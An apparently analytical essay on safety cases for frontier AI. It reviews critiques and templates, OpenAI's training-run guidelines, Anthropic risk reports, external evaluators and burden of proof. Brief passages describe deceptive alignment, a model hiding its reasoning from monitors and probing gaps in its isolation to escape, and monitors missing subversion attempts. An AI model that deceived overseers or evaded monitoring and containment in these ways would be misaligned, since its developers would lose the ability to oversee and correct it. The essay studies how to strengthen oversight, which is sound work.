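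Feakins and colleagues criticize advocates' argument that AI developers should use safety cases because they are common in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They say the argument fails if AI developers don't also adopt the techniques those industries use. It's true that an AI company can't match aviation's safety record just by drawing similar diagrams. But Goemans and colleagues give another reason for using safety cases, which is that writing out an argument shows people exactly where they disagree. That benefit doesn't depend on the comparison with aviation. Goemans and colleagues also presented their template as a proof of concept, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has said that a full case would need further arguments, for instance that the developer has a good safety culture and trained staff.

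As a remedy, Feakins and colleagues propose basing the safety case on risk management that starts before training and continues until the model is retired. Developers would first identify the hazards and remove those they can. They would then make the remaining ones less likely or less harmful, and log what they did. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept what is left. For example, a model may learn about biological weapons from its training data, and nobody can remove every relevant passage from so much text. Training on human feedback makes the model less willing to share the information but doesn't always prevent it, so the developer adds further safety training. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it.

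Their sample GSN diagram follows this plan. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazards. One is help with weapons of mass destruction, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the case has to show what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because a safety case isn't meant to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and severe the harm is. They want risk models to supply material for safety cases.

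Feakins and colleagues recommend a British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", for deciding when a risk is low enough. A risk owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For instance, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing OpenAI needs for the monitored activity, and a developer applying the principle would ask whether the safety gained is worth it. But I doubt that the principle solves a problem they raise, that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. If the harm were infinite, no finite cost could be disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer could never stop. The principle works only if someone gives the catastrophe a finite value. It also needs an upper limit on acceptable risk, since a 10% risk might be extremely expensive to reduce and would still be far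 too high.

AI developers also can't copy aviation's approach completely. Engineers choose the parts of an engine and know what each one does, whereas a model's abilities emerge from training, and its developers often can't explain them. Careful decisions during training are worth documenting, but they provide less assurance than careful engine design, so safety cases for AI will have to rely more on tests than those in aviation do.

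### What OpenAI asks for

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines that move the safety case from deployment into training. OpenAI argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

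*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes the requirements. The documentation must cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring. A colleague then writes a "dissent report", identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Any of the senior reviewers, who include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. This last rule addresses expiry by making permission to train depend on the safety case remaining valid.

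In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. One worry is that a team can address every risk on its list and still miss a danger that nobody listed. Thezvi would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if safeguards stop it. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence both that the isolation worked and that the alignment training failed.

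Published risk reports only partly meet these requirements. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports are to include threat models, evidence, safeguards, a risk analysis and a review of past decisions, which make up much of a safety case. The policy is weaker on outside challenge. Anthropic says only that it will work towards comprehensive, public external review, and thezvi reads the whole policy as a plan the company can change rather than a set of commitments.

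An outside reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion while questioning its argument. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A reader who trusts METR can accept that conclusion, but should not count the report's argument as independent support for it.

Companies that build products on these models also need to see the arguments. The robotics firm in the trial by Barrett and colleagues could have included a "component" safety case for the AI model in its own safety case, much as an aircraft maker relies on evidence about an engine. Google DeepMind had published an argument about scheming that might serve as one, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently provide such cases to customers. OpenAI's guidelines require it to publish its findings about serious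 incidents, but its safety cases go to internal oversight bodies and auditors.

### Confidence and review

Small doubts about subclaims can add up to a large doubt about the whole case. Suppose a safety case needs twenty subclaims and its reviewers are 99% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is about 82%. It could be as high as 99% if the same mistake would make them all false, or as low as 80% if no two could be false together. To guarantee 99.9% confidence without knowing how the doubts overlap, the reviewers would need to be 99.995% sure of each subclaim, far more confidence than a capability test can provide. If a subclaim is false, the case no longer shows that the system won't cause harm, even though the system may still be safe.

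Safeguards that back each other up can share weaknesses, like the layers in the survival stories. A model trying to escape may hide its reasoning from monitors and look for gaps in its isolation, so reviewers need to know how well isolation would contain a model that monitoring had already missed.

People who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, and it is easier to collect evidence for a claim than to look for reasons it might be false. Engineers call the worst result "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm reasoning for related reasons and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt's objection only if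 the people collecting the evidence get credit for finding problems.

Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues use, is meant to counter this pull by requiring a negative view of each case alongside the positive one, and a record of the doubts that remain. They add two checks. The first is to look for simplifications that are false but may be "true enough" for the decision, such as treating a hacking exercise as if it were a real attack. The second is to compare the case with outside sources and explain any surprise. They also worry that AI tools can now produce coherent safety documents that nobody understands, so they would have decision-makers show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. They designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

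Reviewers inside a company may be unable to stop a release even if they understand the case. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that executives ignored two OpenAI employees who warned them by email, months before the July attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned this autumn and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He argued, in a passage that appears in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or laws, to the companies' culture. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices, but these accounts are defeaters for any safety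 case that assumes staff will speak up and managers will listen.

Outside reviewers are under less pressure, but they depend on the company for access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four organisations, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to assess four claims:

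- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the last. If monitors would catch only one attempt in five, there is a 33% chance that they would miss all of five attempts and record no incidents. Apollo should therefore establish what share of attempts monitors can detect before giving much weight to the absence of incidents.

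OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

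### Who has to prove what

A safety case has to show that the risk is low, while an argument for existential risk has to show only that it is not negligible. Both can fail on the same evidence. Suppose a regulator accepts a risk of up to 0.1%, and the evidence about a system is compatible with anything from 0.01% to 5%. The developer cannot show from this evidence that the system is safe enough, and a critic cannot show that the risk is at least 1%, but neither failure proves that the other side is right.

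Refuting one premise of Carlsmith's argument rules out one route to catastrophe, but a safety case fails unless it addresses every route that contributes much to the risk, including unforeseen ones. This makes a safety case much harder to complete, which is one reason developers prefer to limit its top claim to one kind of harm, one setting and one year.

A safety case and Carlsmith's argument can both succeed, because a safety case covers one system and Carlsmith's argument covers everything that people build by 2070. If developers release 100 systems, each with a sound safety case showing a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. The gap between what each safety case shows and the total risk is wider if developers argue only that a model adds little to the existing risk, as in the cyber template. Each developer could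 truthfully say that its model is hardly more dangerous than its competitors' while the total risk from all of them stays high.

However, the standards for a good argument are the same on both sides. Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty is much greater than for a coding agent. They could still ask whether the argument holds together, what facts support it and which of its simplifications are true enough, but the support may have to come from theoretical arguments instead of measurements of a system.

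The burden of proof determines which side loses when neither has proved its point, and who should bear it is a normative question. Safety-critical industries usually put it on whoever wants to operate the dangerous system, since that party creates the risk and knows most about it. Thorstad puts it on those who want governments and donors to spend money on existential risk. These positions are compatible because a company asking for permission to release a model and a campaigner asking for public money are both asking other people to accept a risk or an expense.
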